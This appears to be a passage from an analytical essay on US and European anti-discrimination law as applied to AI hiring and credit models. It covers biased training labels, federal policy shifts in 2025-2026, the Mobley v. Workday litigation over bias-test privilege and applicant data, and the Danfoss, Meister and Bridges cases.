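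In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Pauline Kim (2017) replied that correlation should not suffice. An employer that buys a typing test has to find out whether good typists do better in the job, and they may not. But engineers build a trained model by searching for correlations, so finding one afterwards proves little. Kim would have the employer show that the model is statistically valid and that neither its data nor its construction biased the results.

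Older law gives Kim's position more support than Barocas and Selbst's conclusion might suggest, at least when the label is somebody's opinion. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its employment tests with a study comparing workers' test scores with their supervisors' rankings, which were in effect the labels. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging.

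Similarly, the 1978 guidelines let an employer justify a test with data showing that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of work behaviour. A recruiter's verdict on an application is not work behaviour, so the 88.5% would not count. The company would have to compare the model's scores with how people performed, and it has performance records only for those it hired. Under the guidelines, employers should also check their measures of performance for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

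Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", and the Office of Legal Counsel reads them much more leniently. It argues that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It also argues that courts should presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related, and that an employer should lose only if its practice has no plausible connection to the job. On that reading, the hiring company would almost certainly win the second step, and it might not need an accuracy figure.

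The same lawyers object to the paperwork in the 1978 guidelines, which list 34 "essential" items for a study linking test scores to performance. Two of their examples of excessive detail are relevant to biased data. One is a full description of the performance measures and how the employer collected them, which for a trained model means a description of its labels. The other is any statistical adjustment for a restricted range of scores, a common problem when an employer has results only for the people it hired. Thirty-four items may well be too many for a small firm, but these two would help a court discover that an accuracy figure meant less than it seemed to.

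### A better model with a worse score

At the third step, the claimant has to propose something better, and measured accuracy can make a good proposal look bad.

Suppose that 100 of the 800 women the recruiters marked "unsuitable" could have done the job, and that all the other verdicts were right. The company's model selects 20 of those 100 women. The claimant's expert trains another model on the verdicts of a new panel, which read old applications with the names removed. The new model makes the same decisions about men as the company's model but selects 85 of the 100 misjudged women.

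| | Company's model | Claimant's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Women selected | 250 of 1,000 | 325 of 1,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Share of suitable women selected | 63% | 85% |
| Accuracy against the recruiters' verdicts | 88.5% | 84.75% |
| True accuracy | 85.5% | 88.25% |

The alternative is fairer and more accurate, but it scores almost four points worse on the company's own test. A court that saw only that score would conclude the company had a sound business reason to refuse it.

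How much this matters depends on how effective an alternative must be. The Office of Legal Counsel says an alternative must serve the employer's goals "just as well", taking cost into account, and that a claimant should lose if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". Biased labels tend to make effectiveness debatable. Even with the panel's verdicts in evidence, the company could argue that its recruiters know the job better than the panel does. It could also object to the cost of 75 more interviews, although the claimant could respond by proposing a higher cut-off for everyone.

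The legal basis for such a strict standard is weaker than the opinion suggests. Part of the standard comes from *Wards Cove*, but the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided that case. *Watson* (1988) contains similar language about cost and effectiveness, but only four justices joined that part.

The alternative must also be lawful. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs based on race or sex. In hiring, that probably rules out several of the corrections that Legast and colleagues tried, including the one that changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. The claimant's alternative avoids this problem because it applies one rule to everybody and changes only the answers in the training data.

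Changing the labels might still draw an objection. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it reasons similarly about sex. An employer that reweights its records until the selection rates match would have trouble denying that purpose. An employer that replaces verdicts because a blind panel found them wrong has a better defense, since its purpose is to predict more accurately. Improving true accuracy may be the easiest reason for a correction to defend in court, but employers rarely measure true accuracy.

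### What the federal government changed

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A president cannot repeal a statute, but the order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review their rules.

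That September, the EEOC planned to close all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination by the end of the month, with limited exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The workers would receive letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own. In October, one worker sued the EEOC for closing the investigation of her charge. The EEOC would need statisticians and labour economists to build a case against a hiring model, but the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency eliminated many of those posts.

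In credit, the change went further because the government rewrote the rule. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule, effective 21 July, which says the Act does not provide for that test. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer-law advocacy group NCLC, sets the old and new wording side by side. A lender can still break the new rule with neutral criteria that act as proxies for race or sex, but only if it designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people on that basis. A lender whose model learned from decades of unfair refusals would usually not be breaking the rule.

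The bureau's main reason was that the old rule did not fit the words of the Act. NCLC finds it hard to believe that regulators of both parties misread those words for 50 years. It also points out that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics and that Congress modelled it on *Griggs*. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to set the new rule aside, but did not seek to suspend it in the meantime.

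The opinion on employment followed on 9 June 2026. That month the EEOC also adopted an enforcement plan that puts intentional discrimination first. According to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the commission's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, denounced the plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can have biases built in.

On 6 July, after the opinion, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. On 8 October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The opinion had singled out similar advice on background checks as inconsistent with its reading of Title VII.

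The EEOC appears to have missed its November target for withdrawing the 1978 guidelines, with no public step since the White House review that Law360 reported. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the withdrawal would not change how other federal agencies apply the guidelines. It would also have a downside for employers, because courts have long accepted the guidelines' methods as a way to prove business necessity. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection by race, ethnicity and sex. Without those records, a claimant would struggle even to calculate a selection rate.

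### What still binds the courts

These changes do not repeal any statute, and opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel guide the executive branch but do not bind judges, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. But employers can now use the government's arguments, and Crowell & Moring expects them to. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, presents the opinion as a call for the Supreme Court to "update" *Griggs*, as it updated its test for Voting Rights Act claims earlier in 2026.

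The position differs by type of decision:

| Decision | Federal change | What a private claimant can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, by race or sex | EEOC stopped pursuing disparate impact; Justice Department disputes the usual test | Disparate impact under Title VII |
| Hiring, by age | June 2026 opinion does not address it | Disparate impact, with an easier defence for the employer |
| Mortgages and housing | Housing department proposed repealing its rule in January 2026 | Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act |
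| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | CFPB rule of April 2026, in effect since July, rejects the theory | State law, or a federal claim if the court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| Federally funded programmes, by race | Justice Department removed the theory from its rules in December 2025 | Intentional discrimination only, as since 2001 |

Disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act are secure for now because the Supreme Court accepted them in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). The Court has not decided whether the law allows such claims for ordinary credit. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency, so they do not have to follow either the CFPB's old reading or its new one.

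The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims by older workers in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The test has no third step, so an older applicant challenging a model like those in the Tulane study cannot win just by producing a fairer one that works equally well.

States have kept the theory, and some have extended it. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong credit discrimination laws. It also says Maryland added liability for discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. New Jersey adopted general rules on disparate impact in December 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen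 applicants. These laws may face federal challenges, because the executive order also told the Attorney General to look for grounds to contest them.

### Does the theory push employers to count by race?

The government's constitutional argument starts with the premise that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so almost every employer could face a claim. Because defending a claim is expensive, the Office of Legal Counsel argues, employers protect themselves by adjusting their decisions until the results look balanced across racial groups, which means treating people differently by race. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and on this argument it also forbids the government to pressure private employers into doing so.

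The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court also warned that basing liability on a statistical disparity alone could raise serious constitutional questions.

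The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting hidden intent. If an employer rejects an alternative that costs nothing, works just as well and excludes fewer people, a court may suspect that the exclusion was intentional. This approach would leave little room for claims about biased labels, since the typical defendant has no hidden motive and believes its records are accurate.

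Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied in November 2026 in *Affirming the Constitutionality of Title VII Disparate Impact Doctrine*. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the government has misdescribed the test, because Title VII does not require racial proportionality. They also say the opinion ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions applying disparate impact theory and offers no evidence that the theory forces employers to discriminate. In their view, courts owe the opinion no special weight.

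Kim and Johnson have the better argument on the text of the law. Showing a disparity is only the first step in a case, and an employer with a good justification can keep a practice that excludes one group more than another. Title VII also says that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. The hardest precedent for the government is *Griggs*, in which the company lost despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The government's opinion suggests that the finding was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That doubt may be historically justified, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on it.

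The worry about incentives is harder to dismiss. An employer might change its decisions to avoid the cost of a lawsuit it would win, and New Haven did something close to that. But one city's conduct does not show how often this happens, or whether it does more harm than the unfair exclusions that the theory prevents. The worry gives the hiring company a reason to check the recruiters' verdicts against a blind panel, which would not require it to aim for any particular balance. Matching selection rates by quota would create the problem the government describes.

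### The burden of proof in the European Union

European Union law also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and neither requires proof of intent. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The defendant has a defence if the practice serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Other directives apply the same structure to sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, though EU-wide protection for the last four covers only employment and training. National law therefore governs a lender's model that disadvantages older people.

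The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The claimant can use statistics to do this if national law allows it. The burden then shifts to the defendant to prove that no breach occurred.

The main practical difference from US law is who bears the burden of proof on alternatives. In the US, once an employer has justified a practice, the claimant must identify a better one and prove that it works. In the EU, the employer must prove that its practice was necessary, which is difficult if a less harmful method would have achieved the same aim. If the invented company operated in Europe, it would have to explain why it needed a model trained on its recruiters' opinions instead of having a panel reread the applications without names. It could not do this by showing that the model matched those opinions with 88.5% accuracy.

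The accuracy figure could still impress a judge, because the directives do not explain how to test a model or its labels. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims to change unequal conditions as well as to treat people alike, so measures that accept past decisions as the baseline fit it poorly. This reading would help a claimant only if a court adopted it. The claimant would also need facts that could raise a presumption of discrimination, and the company that runs the model usually holds them.

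## Access to the evidence: Mobley v. Workday and European courts

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco, concerns hiring tools that Workday supplies to thousands of employers. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. After nearly four years, much of the dispute is about who holds the records that could show a disparity and who has to hand them over.

US claimants can use *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and data from the other. Discovery has worked less well in *Mobley v. Workday*, because Workday is a software vendor whose customers hold the applications, and because its lawyers directed its bias tests.

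### The applicants and the tools

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*.

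A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. In 2024 people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product and employers made more than 27 million offers, according to the plaintiffs' figures in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with those odds every time would have roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of 100 rejections in a row. But odds vary a lot between people and jobs, and someone with a 2% chance per application would have a 13% chance of the same run. With so many applicants, some would have a record like Mobley's even if the software were fair, so the plaintiffs need data on large groups to prove a disparity.

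The case has involved four tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application fits the job's requirements |
| Fetch | Suggests people, including past applicants, for open jobs |
| Assessment Connector | Learns which candidates an employer prefers, according to the plaintiffs; only links to other companies' AI, according to Workday |

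Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. If so, any prejudice in the earlier hiring would be in the model's labels. Workday disputes this and told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. That answers only part of the allegation, because other details can reveal a person's group. Mobley's résumé, for example, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

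The allegation also fits some of the tools better than others. The complaint makes it most directly against the Assessment Connector, but Workday's latest filing lists three challenged features and that tool is not one of them. Candidate Skills Match compares two documents, which it could do without learning from past hiring decisions.

### The claims that survived

Workday did not employ Mobley or reject him in its own name, so the plaintiffs had to explain why discrimination law applied to Workday. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could plausibly have acted as its customers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated recommending and rejecting applicants to its tools. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out older applicants, where the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable because the employer chose the rule. Lin dismissed the claims that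 Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the disparate impact claims.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as an opt-in nationwide collective action. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. It excludes applicants if the employer alone chose the screening criteria. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this preliminary step as a low bar. Lin was mainly judging whether the allegations were plausible, not weighing evidence.

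The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what the plaintiffs must eventually prove to show disparate impact: a significant disparity, the specific practice responsible, and a causal link between them. Judge Lin found that Workday's "AI recommendation system" could count as a single practice for now, even if its effects varied between employers.

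She also refused to limit the collective to people who were qualified for the jobs they sought. Plaintiffs don't have to show that they were qualified to make an initial case for disparate impact, and an applicant can ask a court to stop an unfair practice without showing that they would have got the job. The plaintiffs therefore avoid an early argument over whose judgement decides who was qualified. But Lin accepted that including unqualified people might make the disparity harder to prove later.

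In July 2025 she added the HiredScore tools to the case and required Workday to provide a list of customers that used them. Several rulings in 2026 then settled which claims could continue:

- In March, Lin held that older job applicants, and not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held the opposite. She later refused to let Workday appeal the point early, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).
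- In June, she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday can be liable for its own part in a decision even if its customer is not.
- The same ruling let a disability claim go ahead. The plaintiffs allege that the tools can treat medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment as signs of illness.

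Lin had dismissed an earlier version of the disability claim because it gave no facts about how the tools disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The revised version describes a plausible mechanism, but the plaintiffs still have to show that the tools work that way.

### Why the bias tests stayed private

Workday had tested its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results from those tests. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, denied the request, ruling that attorney-client privilege protected all three.

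Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It does not normally protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn* (1981), so a company cannot make a fact secret by telling its lawyer about it. The plaintiffs argued that test data and results are facts about a product, produced by data scientists. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, from the law firm Houston Harbaugh, reports their argument that "parking an attorney on a datafile" could not change that.

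Beeler relied on how Workday had organised the work. One of its in-house lawyers declared that its attorneys had curated the data, that the purpose was to get legal advice, and that the company had not submitted the tests to a regulator. Workday had also limited access to people who needed the material for the legal work. Beeler distinguished this from a lawyer merely ordering a test that engineers would have run anyway.

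She drew on a 2004 ruling, *Suboh v. BellSouth*, which distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it. If a lawyer tests only warehouse jobs in one state and compares applicants above and below the age of 55, anyone who sees that data set can guess what the lawyer was worried about. The opposing side could then use the lawyer's private assessment of the weak points against the company.

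There is also a practical argument for privilege. If companies had to give every bad test result to the people suing them, some would stop testing, and faults they might have found and fixed would stay in their products.

The objection is that a company can tell customers it tests for bias and then keep the findings from the people the tool may have harmed. The plaintiffs said Workday had given up its privilege by advertising its tests in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed, and had done so outside the lawsuit. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had shown some of its 2023 Spotlight test data to an outside auditor, and had failed to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024. These arguments did not persuade her either.

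Privilege also restricts Workday, which would probably have to disclose its tests if it told the court that they showed the tools were fair. Strydom (2026) points out in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that Workday's customers cannot rely on the tests either. An employer that wants to defend its use of the software will need its own evidence.

Favro reports in *AI Governance* that Beeler found the tests had value as evidence of disparate impact, though they were "not the best evidence". On 24 June Lin upheld the privilege ruling, finding it well reasoned.

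The ruling is easier to defend if the plaintiffs can run their own test. Lawyers' choices may be private, but *Suboh* does not protect the raw data, and an independent expert could choose different comparisons. The expert would need the applications, the tools' scores and some record of each applicant's group.

### Who controls the applications

In the same order, Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request that Workday produce its customers' applicant data. A party to a US lawsuit must produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday's standard contract states that customers own their content, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). The contract lets Workday disclose the data when the law requires it, but customers can go to court to stop the disclosure. Beeler concluded that Workday had no legal right to get the data on demand.

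That left open whether Workday, which hosts the records, *possessed* the data, and Lin sent the question back for reconsideration. Strydom reports that in July the court decided Workday did not possess the data, because it sits in separate, password-protected customer accounts that Workday may not freely open.

When Lin approved the collective a year earlier, she thought Workday could probably reach enough data to notify the collective's members, partly because its contracts made an exception for court orders. She was deciding whether notifying people was feasible, while Beeler was applying the rule on producing evidence, so the two rulings do not strictly conflict. The result is still awkward, because Workday's contracts can prevent applicants from getting, through Workday, the scores its own software produced.

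The plaintiffs can still demand records from the employers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some employers replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged everyone to work out a solution.

The plaintiffs caused some of the difficulty themselves. Workday gave them a customer list in October 2025, and by mid-January 2026 they had not sent a demand to any of the customers. Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers had taken months to open some of the documents they had already received. The case therefore does not show how much evidence a well-run effort could have collected.

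### The workforce reports

Beeler granted one of the plaintiffs' requests, ordering Workday to produce its own EEO-1 reports, which are annual counts of its employees, and its records for the office that monitors federal contractors. She found these documents relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities because the company uses the same AI tools in its own hiring.

The reports may help less than the ruling suggests. A claimant in a disparate-impact case need not prove that the defendant knew about the disparity. An EEO-1 report counts employees by job category, race, ethnicity and sex, so it cannot show a gap by age or disability. It also cannot show whom the tools passed over. Under *Wards Cove*, the cannery case, workforce figures alone are not enough to prove disparate impact. The contractor records could be more useful if they include applicants.

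In June, Lin also removed the plaintiffs' new argument that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own applicants, because they had added it without permission. Beeler had considered the reports relevant under either that theory or the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. The reports therefore still matter, but as indirect evidence about tools that other companies used.

The rulings affect different parts of the case:

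| Ruling | Part of the case | Effect for the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's AI can count as one practice, for now | Identifying the practice | Easier, because they do not yet need a separate case for each employer |
| Workday must list customers that used HiredScore's tools | Disparity and cause | Easier, because they know whom to ask and can compare users with non-users |
| Bias tests are privileged | Disparity and cause | Harder, because they must repeat the work with their own expert |
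| Workday does not control or possess applicant data | Disparity and cause | Harder, because they must collect records from many employers |
| Workday must produce its workforce reports | Its knowledge of disparities | Slightly easier, though knowledge is not something they must prove |

The privilege ruling could also affect the search for a less discriminatory alternative. If Workday's lawyers compared versions of a tool and found one that was fairer and worked as well, the plaintiffs would have to find it independently. This affects the race and sex claims but not the federal age claim, which doesn't include a step for considering alternatives.

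### The class motion and Workday's reply

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Unlike a collective action, a class action can cover people who never sign up.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises. One opposes the classes, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

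Workday argues that the case involves no single practice. Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Recruiters and managers then choose whom to reject. On this view, a court would have to examine the decisions job by job to decide whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent.

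Both sides can draw on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). The Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions, and Workday wants its tools to be seen as similar to those managers. But the Court also recognised that a biased test given to every applicant could support a class action, and the plaintiffs want the tools to be treated as that kind of test.

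The differences between customers are a real problem for anyone analysing the data. Pooling employers' figures can hide a gap, as in the earlier example about New York's audits, but it can also create one. In this hypothetical case, a tool treats older and younger applicants equally at both employers:

| | Under 40, recommended | 40 and over, recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
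| Employer B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 0.43 |

The gap appears because most of the older people applied to the employer whose settings let fewer people through. An expert can avoid this by comparing applicants for the same job and then combining the results, so proof is harder but still possible when settings vary. If Spotlight disadvantaged older people and Candidate Skills Match did not, Lin could also consider a separate class for each tool.

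Workday, the defendant, says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused any disparity. If this is accurate, the expert has given the plaintiffs no statistics on age, even though the age claim is the only one Lin has already allowed people to join. In 2025 she suggested using graduation years as a proxy for age when deciding whom to notify. An expert might do the same, but would need the employers' records.

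A gap in interview rates would not by itself show that a tool caused it. Suppose an employer interviewed 20% of its younger applicants and 15% of its older ones before it turned on a tool, and 20% and 10% afterward. If nothing else had changed, the tool would be responsible for the five points added to the gap, but not for the original five. To make such comparisons, an expert has to know when each employer turned on each feature.

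Workday offers a cruder comparison, saying that the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence of fairness because most applications fail anyway. If a tool halved someone's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, they would fail to get one 98 times in 100 instead of 96, and their account of looking for work would hardly change. But the comparison does undercut the idea that a string of rejections is evidence against the software.

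Workday also argues that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Most of the records that could settle this are in its customers' accounts. It is fair to expect plaintiffs to prove that a tool assessed them, but applicants rarely know which features an employer has switched on. In 2025 Workday confirmed that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed.

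Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will look at the evidence for the age collective more closely than she did in 2025. Even if Workday wins, the ruling would decide only whether people can sue together. Individual applicants could still bring their own claims, though few could afford to, given how much data each would need.

### Danfoss and opaque pay

A claimant in Europe may have less power to demand documents than one in the United States, but European courts can sometimes count a defendant's secrecy as evidence against it.

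In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish union challenged the pay system at Danfoss, a manufacturer. Workers in the same grade got the same basic wage, plus individual supplements for training, "mobility" and the like. The workers could not tell how the company had calculated their supplements. In the union's figures for 157 workers, men earned 6.85% more than women on average.

The European Court of Justice held that an employer whose pay system totally lacks transparency must prove that it does not discriminate if a woman shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less on average than men. Without this rule, workers would have had to identify the criterion that caused the gap, which the employer's secrecy made impossible.

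A similar rule would spare the *Mobley* plaintiffs much of the work of identifying a practice and proving cause, but they would still have to show a disparity. The Danish union had pay figures for both sexes, whereas the *Mobley* plaintiffs have struggled to get equivalent figures for applicants.

The Court also reasoned that if "mobility" meant the quality of someone's work and women systematically received less for it, the employer must have applied the criterion wrongly, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. In effect, the Court presumed that the managers' assessments were biased. It assumed as a matter of law that the groups were really equal, and statistical corrections for label bias often assume this equality too. But the Court accepted that employers could reward length of service without special justification.

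The EU has since put a version of the *Danfoss* rule into a directive on pay, which member states had to implement by June 2026. Under the directive, an employer that breaks its pay transparency duties must generally prove that it did not discriminate. The directive does not cover software that screens job applicants.

### Meister and the unexplained rejection

Galina Meister's position was closer to Mobley's. She was born in Russia in 1961 and had an engineering degree that Germany recognised as equivalent to a German one. In 2006 a German company, Speech Design, rejected her for a software job without an interview. It then advertised a similar job and rejected her for that too. The company gave no reasons and would not say whether it had hired someone else. She claimed it had discriminated against her on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin.

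In 2012 the Court of Justice decided that EU discrimination law gave a rejected job applicant no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what basis. But a national court could count an employer's refusal to give any information as one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination, which the employer then has to rebut. The national court should also consider other circumstances, including that she appeared qualified and had twice been refused an interview.

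The ruling helps claimants only to a limited extent. An employer's refusal to share information is only one factor, and the German Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim in 2013. The Court of Justice also assumed that the employer has the information and chooses not to share it. An employer that bought a hiring tool may not know why the tool gave someone a low score. A court could reason that the employer chose to rely on a tool it could not explain, but the Court of Justice did not decide that in *Meister*.

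US judges generally do not treat a valid claim of privilege as a sign of guilt, so Workday's refusal to share its tests does not count against it. But US discovery has given the *Mobley* plaintiffs a customer list and workforce reports, while Meister could not even find out whether anyone had got the job.

### Bridges and the duty to check

South Wales Police used facial recognition cameras at public events to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, argued that the force had failed to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. British law requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal for England and Wales ruled that the force had not met this duty. Bridges did not have to prove that anyone had discriminated against him.

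The police recorded 290 alerts in about a year. Of the 188 for men, 66% were wrong, and of the 102 for women, 82% were wrong. The force attributed the difference to two women on the list whose features were so generic that they matched many other faces. But the court pointed out that the system almost immediately deleted the faces of people who did not trigger an alert, so nobody knew how many men and women, or people of each race, it had scanned. Without those totals, the force could not calculate how often the system wrongly flagged members of each group.

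The software's supplier would not disclose the details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court thought this might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty. An officer checked each match before acting on it, but the court held that this was not enough either. The judges recognised that there was no clear evidence the software was biased, but found that the force had broken the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out.

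The duty covers public bodies and others carrying out public functions, so a private employer that bought the same software would not have it. An organisation under the duty must investigate the tool it wants to use, even if no one has proved harm.

South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test their software on volunteers whose identity and ethnicity the testers knew. In results published in 2023, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches by race or sex when the match threshold was 0.6 or higher. At lower settings, the software wrongly matched Black people more often than others.
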